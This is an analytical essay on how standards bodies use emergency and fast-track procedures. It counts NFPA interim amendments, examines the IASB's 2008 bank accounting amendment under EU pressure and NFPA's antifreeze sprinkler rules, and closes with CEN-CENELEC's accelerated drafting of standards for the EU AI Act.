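NFPA gives every proposed Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA) a log number. The ballot on No. 1711, an update to the battery-storage rules, went out in May 2023. In April 2026, HFM Magazine listed No. 1901, on oxygen and medical air outlets in health care buildings, as open for comment. That is 190 proposals in about 35 months, or roughly 65 a year.

Two older numbers extend the estimate back to 2017. NFPA published No. 1341 for comment in September 2017 (NFPA, 2017) and No. 1486 in March 2020 (NFPA, 2020).

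| Period | Log numbers | Proposals | Months | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 to March 2020 | 1341 to 1486 | 145 | 30 | 58 |
| March 2020 to May 2023 | 1486 to 1711 | 225 | 38 | 71 |
| May 2023 to April 2026 | 1711 to 1901 | 190 | 35 | 65 |
| Whole period | 1341 to 1901 | 560 | 103 | 65 |

The log numbers are not in strict date order. No. 1915 was open for comment in late May 2026 (HFM Magazine), but NFPA posted No. 1894 about a month later (Health Facilities Management, 2026). An error of about 20 numbers would change the estimate for the last 35 months by about seven a year, but the estimate for the whole period by only two or three. The long-run figure of 65 is therefore fairly reliable, but the differences between the shorter periods may not be meaningful.

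Some of these proposals fail. NFPA does not appear to publish yearly totals of proposals or amendments issued, but one meeting gives some idea of the success rate. On 17 August 2017 the Standards Council issued 28 amendments, with log numbers between 1241 and 1291. That range contains 51 numbers, so at least 55 per cent of the proposals in it succeeded. The share may be higher, because the Council could have issued others at different meetings, and No. 1287 was still awaiting comments.

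The Council issued 21 of the 28 amendments together with new 2018 editions, and NFPA put the changes straight into the text. Seven of them amended a single standard, on protective clothing for emergency crews dealing with hazardous materials and terrorism. Because the 21 were last-minute changes to documents about to be published, much of the use of NFPA's emergency route that summer had nothing to do with a long wait between editions.

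NFPA has more than 300 codes and receives about one proposal per code every four or five years, or roughly one per edition. But the proposals are very unevenly spread. NFPA numbers the amendments to each edition in order, and it had reached the eighth amendment to the 2024 Fire Code on 25 August 2023. By 15 April 2026 it had reached the twenty-ninth, according to HFM Magazine.

### What counted as an emergency in September 2017

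The September 2017 issue of *NFPA News* contains the full text of 34 proposals, with the submitters' reasons for calling them emergencies. NFPA recognises six grounds, and a proposal needs only one. Many submitters claimed two, so the figures below add up to more than the number of proposals. In the last column, proposals about the same problem count as one matter.

| Ground claimed | Proposals (of 34) | Separate matters (of 8) |
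|---|---|---|
| An error or omission that the regular revision overlooked | 31 | 5 |
| A benefit that would lessen a known hazard | 23 | 3 |
| Unintended or unjustified harm to a product or method | 3 | 3 |
| A conflict within or between NFPA standards | 1 | 1 |
| A previously unknown hazard | 1 | 1 |

Only one proposal, No. 1317, concerned a newly found hazard. Nightclubs, caterers and disc jockeys were buying machines that throw up a column of sparks. Sellers advertised the sparks as cold, but according to the submitter they were hot enough to burn people or set fire to nearby materials. The fuel also contained titanium, which needs a type of extinguisher that most venues do not have. The machines had not been on the market when the committee wrote its rules for indoor fireworks. Some local officials required permits and a licensed operator, while others required nothing. The proposal only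 had to add a definition to bring the machines under the existing rules.

Twenty of the 34 proposals concerned tests of fire-safety systems that work together, such as a sprinkler that sets off an alarm. NFPA had recently published a separate standard for such tests. Some committees had adopted it for the types of building they covered, and others had rejected it, in some cases apparently because it was too burdensome for simple systems. As a result, the 2018 editions of two NFPA codes required tests in some buildings and not in others. Critics had prepared motions for NFPA's annual meeting to delete every reference to the testing standard, but they agreed to drop the motions and have the text fixed through TIAs. People who had disagreed during the ordinary procedure thus used the emergency route to carry out a compromise.

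Seven more proposals came from one person, who had found mistakes in a standard on rescue workers' qualifications, where the published text did not match what the committee had approved. Most of the seven corrected lists of required skills, but one restored two requirements for mine and tunnel rescuers that had been lost in editing: recognising when conditions were too dangerous to enter, and knowing how to use emergency breathing equipment to save themselves. These faults fall under "error or omission", as a wrong section number would, so the tally does not show how serious the problems were.

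Another proposal claimed both an error and a known hazard. NFPA's rules for maintaining fire pumps called for annual checks that technicians could make only by opening a live electrical controller, which exposed them to a possible electric arc. The submitter wanted to limit those checks to what technicians could do with the controller closed.

All three proposals that claimed harm to a product would have loosened a requirement:

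- A mobile refuelling company wanted to let small fuel trucks work about 3 metres from buildings instead of 7.6. It argued that the new rules would put several companies out of business and that the industry had no reported fires.
- Another submitter wanted to relax fire ratings for the cables of emergency radio systems, because suitable cables were hard to buy.
- An employee of a fire-extinguisher manufacturer wanted to halve the minimum rating for extinguishers at aircraft refuelling points. Otherwise, the submitter wrote, airports around the world would have to replace most of their equipment.

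The last two proposals, from a Honeywell employee, would have required accessories built into firefighters' equipment to meet the NFPA standards for those accessories. The submitter wrote that a loophole had existed "for decades" and that NFPA had to close it immediately. An old danger can still be serious, but the submitter needed to explain why this one could not wait until the next revision.

This is a single newsletter issue, and it is unusual because it contained about half as many proposals as NFPA normally receives in a year. Counting the testing package as one matter makes the result less lopsided, but newly found hazards still account for only one in eight. It would take several more issues from different years to tell whether that share is typical.

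### How far the urgency test filters proposals

NFPA's grounds for emergency amendments can be interpreted broadly. NFPA's *Tentative Interim Amendment Ballot* (2021) concerned advice on inspecting and testing fire alarms, and the stated emergency was the chance to lessen a known hazard. According to the explanation, the new text would make it easier for officials to allow delays in inspections and tests. Given the date, the hazard was probably COVID-19, and delaying visits to buildings may well have been sensible. Still, the amendment let alarms go untested for longer, so an emergency amendment in NFPA's records does not necessarily address an urgent fire danger.

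Committee members vote separately on urgency, which is supposed to screen out proposals that could wait for the next edition. In the preliminary ballot on No. 1486, an amendment to the energy storage standard, 31 of 40 members voted. Five opposed the change on technical merit, and only those five voted that it was not an emergency. One other member abstained on urgency.

One ballot proves little, since the matter may have been urgent. Anyone with access to NFPA's ballots could check whether the pattern is common by counting the members who vote yes on merit and no on urgency. If almost none do so over many ballots, the urgency question adds hardly anything to the merit question.

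### Provisional standards and trade notifications

ANSI's provisional standards are harder to count than NFPA's amendments. The announcements appear in ANSI's weekly bulletin, *Standards Action*. The issue of 5 September 2025 has 60 pages (ANSI, 2025), and a year of issues that long would total about 3,100 pages. Searching for the letters "PS" and "PA" in the numbers of standards would reduce the number of pages to read. ANSI could make this search unnecessary by keeping a public list of provisional texts with their expiry dates.

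There is some reason to expect few provisional standards. A developer that uses the provisional procedure must follow up with the ordinary one and respect the two-year limit. UL avoided both obligations by issuing its hoverboard requirements as an outline of investigation, and AAMI avoided them by calling its ventilator guidance a Consensus Report. Such documents are outside the ANSI system, so even a complete count of provisional standards would not include them.

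Governments notify the World Trade Organization (WTO) of new technical regulations on a form where they mark the relevant article of the trade agreement. Urgent measures have their own articles, 2.10.1 for technical regulations and 5.7.1 for procedures that check whether products comply, so a researcher can count the notices marked with either. The form also has a field for the measure's objective, "including the nature of urgent problems where applicable", as in WTO (2025), a notice about railway radio frequencies in Europe. These entries would show what governments had treated as urgent.

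Members notify food safety and animal and plant health measures under a different agreement. They made 2,496 such notifications in 2025, up 16 per cent from 2,147 in 2024, according to Food Safety News' *Overall SPS notices up but EU submissions fall* (2026). That total includes both routine and urgent measures, so the rise does not show that governments faced more emergencies. The total is useful only for calculating what share of measures were urgent.

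### Why the rates differ

OSHA issued 11 emergency standards in just over 50 years. Even if NFPA issues only half of the proposals it receives, it uses its emergency route more than a hundred times as often as OSHA. Some of the difference is due to scale, because NFPA maintains hundreds of codes and OSHA acts only on the gravest workplace dangers. But three other differences between the organisations probably matter more.

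How often an emergency route is used depends partly on how broad its trigger is. The National Fire Protection Association can act on an overlooked error, whereas the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has to show grave danger. The trigger also affects how easy it is to interpret a count of uses. The US Federal Aviation Administration can send an emergency airworthiness directive straight to the owners and operators of an aircraft type when a defect needs immediate action. Each directive concerns an unsafe condition in a particular product, so the number issued in a year is a reasonable guide to how many urgent defects the agency acted on.

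The number of US federal rules issued without prior public comment is a much poorer guide to emergencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, an agency can skip comment for good cause, which covers cases where comment would be impracticable, against the public interest or simply unnecessary. An agency can therefore use the same exception for a disease outbreak and for a trivial correction, so a total that includes the trivial rules overstates the amount of emergency rulemaking.

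How often a route is used also depends on how much work it takes and how much goodwill it loses. A person who proposes a TIA has to supply the wording and a justification, but has no further duties if it passes. The 20 proposals on connected systems repeated much of the same explanation, so the later ones took little extra work. By contrast, NERC's board had used section 321, which lets it bypass a failed ballot, only twice by early 2025. Overruling the companies that supply much of a body's expertise loses their goodwill, which discourages casual use.

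Legal risk probably explains most of OSHA's restraint, given how often it has lost in court. Opponents of an NFPA amendment have less reason to sue, because they can try to persuade regulators not to adopt it.

A long ordinary procedure seems to increase use of an emergency route only when the emergency route takes little effort and carries little risk. Within NFPA, the long wait does make the emergency route more attractive. The submitter of the spark-machine proposal, for example, argued that waiting for the normal cycle could lead to deaths. OSHA's ordinary rules take even longer than a new edition of an NFPA code, yet OSHA hardly ever uses its emergency power.

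### Reading a high or a low count

A high count of emergency amendments is weak evidence of danger. It may reflect poor editing, as with the rescue standard, or a revision procedure with no other way to fix mistakes that people notice just before publication. A body that gave committees a short period to correct their final text might issue far fewer emergency amendments while facing the same hazards. A high count doesn't prove abuse either, because correcting a bad rule quickly is often right.

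A low count is just as ambiguous, because there may have been few hazards, the body may have feared a lawsuit, or developers may have published their urgent texts under another name. Some urgent work also goes through a shortened version of the ordinary procedure. In August 2017 NFPA's Standards Council set special schedules for its first standards on energy storage and on drones used by emergency services, because people in those fields needed them immediately. NFPA expected both by the end of 2018. Neither project adds to the number of TIAs.

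To find out whether an emergency route is underused, it is better to start from the hazards. A reviewer could list the serious accidents and newly found dangers in a field over ten years, then check how long the standards body took to respond to each and by what procedure. This would reveal cases in which nobody proposed an emergency rule.

For a route in regular use, a standards body could publish a yearly table of proposals received and amendments issued, grouped by the reason given for using the route and counting related proposals as one. NFPA already collects most of this information on its ballots. The most useful addition would be what happened to each amendment in the next full revision. If committees usually confirm emergency texts unchanged, the faster procedure is probably producing sound rules, but if they often rewrite them, the body should restore some of the scrutiny it removed.

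## How emergency routes fail and what guards against it

Individual cases can show whether an emergency route works well, but yearly counts of emergency amendments do not. A standards body may give in to outside pressure, act on weak evidence, or let its emergency procedure become the normal way to fix mistakes. It may also end a temporary rule too early or too late.

### Outside pressure: the 2008 accounting amendment

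The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body in London that writes accounting standards, which 113 countries were adopting by 2008. In October of that year, during the financial crisis, it relaxed a standard for banks without asking for public comment.

Before the change, banks had to record assets they held for trading at fair value, which is roughly their current selling price. Falling prices therefore reduced banks' profits and the capital that regulators require them to hold to absorb losses. Banks recorded ordinary loans at amortised cost, which ignores a fall in market price unless there is evidence of a lasting loss. The amendment let banks move some trading assets from fair value to amortised cost and backdate the move to 1 July. Suppose a bond was worth €100 on 1 July and €80 on 30 September. A bank that reclassified it in October could keep it at about €100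 and leave the €20 loss out of its profits.

The European Commission's announcement, carried in Mondo Visione's *Accounting Standards* (2008), gives most of the sequence.

| Date in 2008 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 October | European leaders meeting in Paris raise the issue |
| 7 October | EU finance ministers ask for a solution by the end of the month, to apply to third-quarter accounts |
| Week before 13 October | The Trustees who oversee the IASB agree to suspend its normal procedure |
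| 13 October | The IASB issues the amendment |
| 14 October | The EU's accounting adviser, EFRAG, recommends adoption, also without public consultation |
| 15 October | A committee of member states votes in favour, and the amendment becomes part of EU rules |
| 27 October | The Commission asks the IASB for three more changes by the end of the year |

An IASB standard binds European companies only after the EU adopts it, and the EU can leave out parts it dislikes. Sir David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) that the Commission had legislation ready to do this. He called it "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". In his account, the Commission's version would have let banks move assets without any controls or disclosure, so the board quickly issued its own version that required both.

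Liz Murrall of the Investment Management Association, who observed the board's meeting, said the board considered an eight-day consultation but decided there was too much pressure from the EU. The board had time only to check its text with the American standard-setter, the US securities regulator and the major accounting firms. A month later, Tweedie admitted that the transition rules contained a mistake and blamed the lack of consultation.

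The finance ministers' end-of-October deadline left time for a short consultation. An eight-day consultation starting on 13 October would have ended ten days before the deadline, and EU adoption took only two days. But banks were about to publish their third-quarter accounts, and the Commission might have acted first.

Paul Boyle, head of Britain's Financial Reporting Council, defended the board, arguing that the alternative would have been even worse. Russell Picot, speaking for British banks, welcomed the amendment because American banks already had a similar option, but he also wanted a fast procedure that included consultation. Boyle's argument is a persuasive defence of what the board did that week, but by giving way, the board showed the Commission that a threat could produce a new rule within days.

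According to IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008), the Commission's next letter asked for further changes, including letting banks reclassify assets that they had chosen to record at fair value. The IASB (2008) had pointed out two weeks earlier that American rules did not permit this, so equal treatment with American banks could no longer justify the request.

### Which banks used the option

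*Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2012) covers 302 listed banks that used the IASB's standards. More than a third reclassified assets, which added €22.7 billion to their combined profits. Reclassification was more common among large European firms. European securities regulators found that 61 of 100 used it in their 2008 accounts, according to IAS Plus' *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments* (2009).

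A later study, *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, examined why banks reclassified assets. Of the 302 banks in its sample, 124 did so in 2008, and 82 of these gained regulatory capital as a result. The gain came to €19.1 billion, about 9 per cent of the capital that the banks raised or saved that year by all the methods studied. Government support contributed €107.8 billion.

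Banks with the least spare capital were the most likely to reclassify assets. They could have been trying either to meet regulators' minimum capital requirements or to report better profits, so the study compared countries with different capital rules. In some countries, regulators already disregarded price changes on certain assets when they calculated a bank's capital, so reclassifying those assets added little or nothing to it. Banks there were less likely to reclassify them, which is good evidence that many banks were trying to meet the minimum.

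The relief did not last, and banks that reclassified were in worse financial condition than others in the following years, especially if they received no government support. The option may not have caused this, because weaker banks were more likely to use it. Share prices fell by about 1 per cent more than expected when a bank announced that it was using the option, unless it announced other support at the same time. But the 2012 paper found that a small group of the most troubled banks gained when the IASB announced the amendment.

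In 2009 only eight banks gained capital from reclassifying. The study attributes the drop to the end of backdating, which had let banks see exactly which losses they would avoid before they decided to reclassify. Backdating was therefore a large part of the option's appeal, and public comment might have drawn attention to it.

The old reclassifications continued to affect accounts for years. The CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals, calculated that the German bank Commerzbank avoided losses worth 17 per cent of its equity in 2011 alone.

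This research seems to weaken two arguments for the amendment. One was that disclosure would protect investors, because banks had to report in their notes what they had moved and how this affected their accounts. But Bischof and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of the reclassifying banks did not fully comply. The gap between the buying and selling prices of these banks' shares widened, a sign that some investors feared others knew more than they did.

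The other argument was that European banks should be treated the same as American banks. The same paper identified only six American banks, out of more than 600, that had used their version of the option. Few American banks recorded many assets at fair value, and they could not backdate a reclassification. American rules also made it harder to avoid recording later losses. European banks therefore received a more generous option than American banks had.

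### Comment rules after 2008

The foundation that runs the IASB then debated whether to write an emergency procedure. In *Constitution Review documents*, Seidenstein (2009) passed the Trustees a June 2009 memo from the foundation's oversight committee. The memo records that some participants wanted a fast procedure so that the board would not be caught unprepared again, while others thought the existing 30-day consultation was fast enough. Most public commenters opposed a fast procedure but accepted that one might be necessary. They wanted at least 30 days for comment and a clear list of triggers.

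The committee replied that nobody can list every emergency in advance and recommended leaving the constitution unchanged. The Trustees did adopt an emergency procedure in January 2010. The IASC Foundation (2010), as the organisation was then called, limited it to "the most exceptional circumstances", which it did not define. The procedure required approval from at least 75 per cent of the Trustees, so six of the 22 could block a request.

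The current rules are in the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026).

| Type of draft | Comment period | Who must approve a shorter period |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normally at least 120 days | Not applicable |
| Package of minor improvements | At least 90 days | Not applicable |
| Narrow and urgent | At least 30 days | The Trustees' oversight committee |
| Exceptional circumstances | Less than 30 days, but never none | At least 75 per cent of the Trustees |

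The ban on skipping comment entirely is the most useful of these rules. A chairman facing a threat like the one in 2008 can now answer that the board has no power to publish without consulting. But the handbook sets no minimum comment period for exceptional circumstances, so a single day would be allowed. The Trustees' vote may not protect against political pressure either, because the Trustees agreed to suspend the procedure in 2008. A fixed minimum of seven or ten days would be harder to weaken under pressure.

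The handbook also gives governments a formal way to ask for urgent action. A Monitoring Board of public authorities, which the foundation created in 2009, may refer a matter to the IASB only if all its members agree that it warrants referral. The IASB must report, usually within 30 days, on what it is doing about the matter. It may decline to take the matter up if it explains why, and the Monitoring Board may not challenge its decision. These rules prevent one government from using the referral procedure for its own purposes, but a government can still threaten to legislate, as the Commission did.

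### The 2020 lease amendment

The IASB held a very short consultation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many landlords were reducing or postponing rent, and the leases standard required each tenant company to assess whether such a change was a "lease modification" that needed special accounting. The board proposed letting tenants skip this assessment. The Trustees approved a 14-day comment period on 17 April 2020, according to IAS Plus' *IASB publishes proposed amendment regarding COVID-19-related rent concessions* (2020), and the board published its draft a week later.

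The IASB received 110 comment letters on the draft, according to IAS Plus' *IASB votes to finalize IFRS 16 amendment* (2020). On 15 May, a week after comments closed, the IASB (2020) extended the relief to payments due up to 30 June 2021. It also required companies to disclose how much the rent reductions had affected their profits, and dropped a separate disclosure requirement about the first year of use. The board planned to issue the final text around 28 May, 34 days after the draft.

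Two weeks was therefore long enough to get useful comments on a narrow question. It might have been too short for a new subject or for people who had to translate the draft first, a difficulty commentators had raised in the debate about the emergency procedure. The 2020 case was also easier politically, because the amendment mainly saved tenants work and did not help banks meet a legal minimum.

Signs of outside pressure include a new rule that appears days after a powerful government demands it, on that government's timetable, and further demands soon afterwards. A standards body should keep a minimum comment period. It should also publish all requests for urgent action so that outsiders can compare what the government asked for with what it got.

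### Weak evidence: antifreeze in home sprinklers

Water in sprinkler pipes can freeze in an unheated attic, so installers sometimes add antifreeze. The usual types, glycerin and propylene glycol, can burn if the mixture is too strong. According to the California State Fire Marshal, NFPA's research on the danger was prompted by two incidents in homes where the sprinkler systems were under high pressure. At least one resident died. NFSA's *Antifreeze Systems…But, it's Spring* describes an apartment fire in which a flash fire occurred when a sprinkler opened. The system's design called for a mixture with 60 per cent glycerin.

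The New Jersey Division of Fire Safety (2010) summarised the fire tests that followed. Mixtures with 70 per cent glycerin or 60 per cent propylene glycol caused flash fires. The spray did not ignite in tests with up to 50 per cent glycerin or 40 per cent propylene glycol.

NFPA changed its rules three times in about two years, each time by Tentative Interim Amendment.

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | No antifreeze in new home sprinkler systems |
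| March 2011 | Ready-mixed solutions with up to 48 per cent glycerin or 38 per cent propylene glycol; stronger ones only if specially listed |
| 2012 | New systems may use only solutions that a testing laboratory has listed as not igniting; owners of older systems must phase out traditional solutions by 2022 |

NFPA's Standards Council met on 3 to 5 August 2010 and considered six proposals, two for each of NFPA's three sprinkler installation standards, according to the American Fire Sprinkler Association. The Council announced the antifreeze ban on 16 August, five days after NFPA's final test report. TheBigRedGuide reports that the committees for all three standards opposed the restriction, but the Council overrode them. The Council also told the committees to keep working on the question using the recent tests. William Koffel, a fire protection engineer, writes in *The Latest in Antifreeze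 Sprinkler Systems* that people considered the ban conservative.

The ban was stricter than the test results required. The limits that replaced it were only two percentage points below the strongest mixtures that had not ignited, so the Council might have set limits immediately. But a few tests cannot cover every sprinkler, water pressure and room, and an installer who mixes antifreeze on site can get the proportions wrong. The 2011 amendments required ready-mixed solutions to prevent such mistakes.

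Acting quickly is easy to defend in this case. Antifreeze can stay in a home's pipes for years, whereas builders had to do without it for less than seven months. The 2010 ban also left existing systems alone, so making the rule too strict would have done relatively little harm. Changing the rule as new evidence arrived was sensible too.

The repeated changes made the rules harder to follow. NFPA issued safety alerts in July 2010, August 2010 and April 2011, and the third replaced the first two, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NFPA Establishes Sprinkler Antifreeze Requirements* (2011). A builder who had read only the August alert would have thought all antifreeze was still forbidden in new homes. New Jersey published a bulletin in May 2011 to explain the sequence to its officials.

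In 2012 the committee for NFPA 25, the standard on inspecting and maintaining sprinklers, approved an amendment that would have let some owners exceed the limits if they first had a "deterministic risk assessment", a study of how particular fires would develop in the building. The Council struck out these exceptions on 30 August. A committee member's post, IFPA's *NEW ANTIFREEZE TIA* (2012), reports that the Council was unconvinced by the committee's reasons for exempting certain types of building and unoccupied areas.

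By 10 September the committee was voting on another emergency amendment to restore the exceptions. The new version specified who could carry out an assessment and what it had to consider. The same member voted against it, noting in IFPA's *Emergency TIA attached* (2012) that a permitted mixture already protected pipes down to about −26 °C.

In both 2010 and 2012, the Council was stricter than the committees that knew the subject best. This check is valuable when a committee wants an exception it cannot support with tests. It could do harm if a council overruled sound technical advice because a ban looked safer, and the August 2010 decision came fairly close to that.

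Repeated changes to a limit are a sign of weak evidence, as is publishing a rule before the tests it relies on are complete. A body can also lose in court when its evidence is weak, as OSHA did over its 1983 asbestos rule. A body that has to act early should publish the test data with the rule, specify what further results would make it relax or tighten the limit, and set a date to review those results. Officials would then have some warning of the next change.

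### Routine use

An emergency route becomes routine when people use it mainly for things nobody would ordinarily call emergencies. NFPA's route shows signs of this, since only one of 34 proposals in a 2017 newsletter claimed a newly found hazard.

There is a good case that routine use of the emergency route for small corrections is harmless. A small correction needs less debate than a new requirement, and NFPA's route keeps public comment and a committee vote. A mistaken amendment also lasts only until the next edition, unless the committee confirms it. Opponents of routine use would need to show that leaving a known error in print is better.

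Routine use of emergency routes can weaken the ordinary procedure. A committee that can repair its text afterwards has less reason to get it right the first time. People who lose an argument can also reopen it when there is less time and fewer people take part. The antifreeze committee, for example, tried to restore its exceptions within two weeks of losing them. Small organisations suffer most, because they may be able to follow a revision every three years but not frequent amendments in between.

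The second argument is stronger for contested changes than for corrections. Nobody loses much influence when a committee adds a missing unit to a table. But if an amendment changes who pays for something or how much risk is acceptable, the people affected need the full procedure unless waiting is dangerous. An auditor could check whether the number of late corrections is growing, as a sign that committees are becoming careless.

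The IASB's package of minor improvements is a possible remedy. The board collects small, unrelated corrections and publishes them together for at least 90 days of comment. The corrections may not introduce new principles or change existing ones. If the board needs several meetings to agree on an item, the IFRS Foundation treats this as a sign that the issue is too fundamental for the package. A body with a similar procedure for minor corrections could reserve the word "emergency" for dangers.

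Those who value speed could object that 90 days is too long to leave a dangerous misprint in force. A standards body could address this by correcting dangerous misprints through the emergency route and leaving harmless ones for the package.

### Temporary rules that stay

The 2020 lease relief originally covered only payments due by 30 June 2021. In March 2021 the board extended it by a year. The IFRS Foundation's *Covid-19-Related Rent Concessions beyond 30 June 2021* (2021) explains that landlords were still granting concessions and that the pandemic had been worse than the board expected. Almost everyone who commented supported the extension, including almost all the investors and others who use company accounts.

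Two board members, Nick Anderson and Zachary Gast, voted against the extension. They argued that investors had supported the original relief because it was short, and that extending it would make companies that used it even harder to compare with those that did not. They also pointed out that one of the original reasons for the relief no longer applied, because tenants who were new to the lease standard in 2020 had a year's experience with it by 2021. The board acknowledged this point but still thought the extension was consistent with its original aims.

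This was a mild case, because the board gave new reasons, consulted again and kept an end date. A more serious case is ICAO's ban on lithium-ion battery cargo in passenger aircraft, which was expected to last two years and has lasted more than ten. The dissenters identified a problem that also applies to these longer-lived rules. People accept an emergency measure partly because it will end, so each extension changes what they agreed to.

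Extending a rule for reasons that no longer apply is a warning sign. A standards body should have to justify each extension as if it were proposing the rule for the first time, and publish any dissents with the decision. If the danger continues, supporters of the rule should be able to produce recent evidence of it fairly quickly, though they may object that making the case again wastes time.

### Temporary rules that lapse too soon

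OSHA withdrew most of its 2021 emergency standard for health care workplaces before it had a permanent replacement. This left hospitals with general duties to protect their staff but no detailed federal standard for COVID-19.

A longer time limit would have reduced this risk but made it easier for a temporary rule to become permanent through neglect. Some defenders of strict expiry dates think the gap is worth accepting, because a committee that expects an extension has little reason to finish. Their argument is stronger when a committee is wasting time than when its ordinary procedure cannot finish within the limit.

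A standards body can spot the problem early by comparing the expiry date with how long its last few projects took. It should start the ordinary procedure immediately (ANSI requires this within 45 days) and check progress halfway through the temporary rule's life. If no draft is out for public comment by then, a gap is likely. One extension would be reasonable if the danger persists and the committee has published a draft. Without a draft, the body could keep only the parts of the rule that have proved useful, or ask a regulator to issue an order that covers the gap.

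### Warning signs for an auditor

An auditor can look for the following signs in a standards body's records. Each may have an innocent explanation, so finding one justifies asking questions but does not prove failure. The safeguards are meant for bodies that cannot explain the signs satisfactorily.

| Warning sign | Records to check | Possible innocent explanation | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule follows within days of a demand from a government or large firm | Letters, speeches and minutes, in date order | The requester had found a real danger | Publish all requests; fix a minimum comment period in days |
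| The people who benefit can backdate the rule or choose with hindsight | Effective date and transition rules | The harm had already begun | Apply the rule only from publication, unless the body justifies backdating |
| Nobody checks whether users meet the conditions attached to a relaxed rule | Inspection reports; a sample of disclosures | The rule is too new for anyone to have reported yet | Name an enforcer before the rule takes effect |
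| A technical limit changes more than once in two years | Amendment history beside the dates of test reports | Better tests became available | Publish the data and a review date with the first version |
| A committee uses the emergency route to reopen a decision it has just lost | Earlier decisions on the same clause | The committee has new evidence | Require new evidence for a repeat proposal |
| Most emergency amendments correct errors or omissions | Stated grounds, counting related proposals as one | A single badly edited edition | Create a separate procedure for minor corrections |
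| An extension relies on reasons that no longer apply | Reasons for the original rule and for each extension | Other reasons are still valid | Require recent evidence; publish dissents |
| Half of a temporary rule's life has passed and no permanent draft is open for comment | Project plan and expiry date | The danger is ending and no permanent rule is needed | Review progress at the halfway point; allow one conditional extension |

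## The accelerated European standards for the AI Act

In October 2025 the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, shortened their procedure for a group of overdue standards they were writing to support the EU's AI Act. This is the main case so far of standards bodies dropping consensus steps for AI standards. By late 2026 one of the standards had completed the process.

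### What the AI Act needs from standards

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. A provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The Act states these duties in general terms and does not set, for example, the share of qualified applicants that a hiring program may wrongly reject.

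Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. As the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

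CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint technical committee, JTC 21, which they had set up in June 2021. Its working groups draft the texts, and national standards bodies vote on them. The committee had 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them in spring 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and review drafts but do not write them.

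### How the first deadline passed

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. The original deadline was April 2025 according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation on JTC 21's progress, but August 2025 according to Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. A new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026.

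The high-risk duties were due to start the same month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if the committee had met the new deadline. In September 2025, the committee did not expect to meet it and projected the first deliveries for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

The presentation lists three difficulties: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported from the committee's November meeting that the Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, because a committee can have many members but few who can write a requirement that an inspector could check.

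The committee also could not simply borrow an international text, though doing so had helped the engineers who wrote emergency ventilator guidance in 2020. ISO and IEC had published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, but the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not fully match the Act, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. One problem is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, whereas a standard for the Act must not leave such choices to the provider.

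### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC began by pausing the committee's registration of new AI projects that did not serve the Commission's request. The pause started on 30 September 2025 and was to last until the working groups had dealt with the public enquiry comments on the requested standards.

On 14–16 October the boards adopted two stronger measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* states that the aim is to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

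Under the first measure, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. The group would send the finished drafts to the working groups "for information and final comments". The drafts would then go to public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and anyone in a member country can comment.

The second measure allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry, without the usual round of corrections and formal vote. JTC 21 would hold any comments for the next version and begin work on it immediately after publication.

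CEN and CENELEC can skip the vote even when comments have exposed real faults, which goes further than ISO's similar shortcut. An ANSI provisional standard can also be published with comments unresolved, but it expires. The October package set neither an expiry date for the European standards nor a deadline for their second versions.

Removing the final vote can also make a draft less likely to pass the earlier one. A national body that broadly supports a draft would usually vote yes and attach its corrections. If the committee is going to set those corrections aside, a body that considers one of them essential has a good reason to vote no.

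### The objections and the reply

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people inside the committee had spoken against the move. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's commentary, critics thought that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken the principle of consensus. Some drafters expected the process to seriously harm standardisation. CMS adds that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which the experts found it hardest to agree.

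CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were "exceptional and temporary". They said the small group would only consolidate the drafts, and that the working groups would still see each draft before a public enquiry open to all. According to CMS, the two bodies also relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure. ETUC (2025) reported in November that the chair of JTC 21 then wrote an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

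The reply is fairly convincing on the drafting group. Small groups wrote most of the successful urgent standards of recent years, and a larger body can still find their mistakes. The reply is weaker on the comments. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, trade unions, for example, reviewed two drafts in June 2025 and sent the committee joint comments on protecting workers. A union that raised a similar point at the enquiry might now have to wait for a second edition to address it, while employers used the first.

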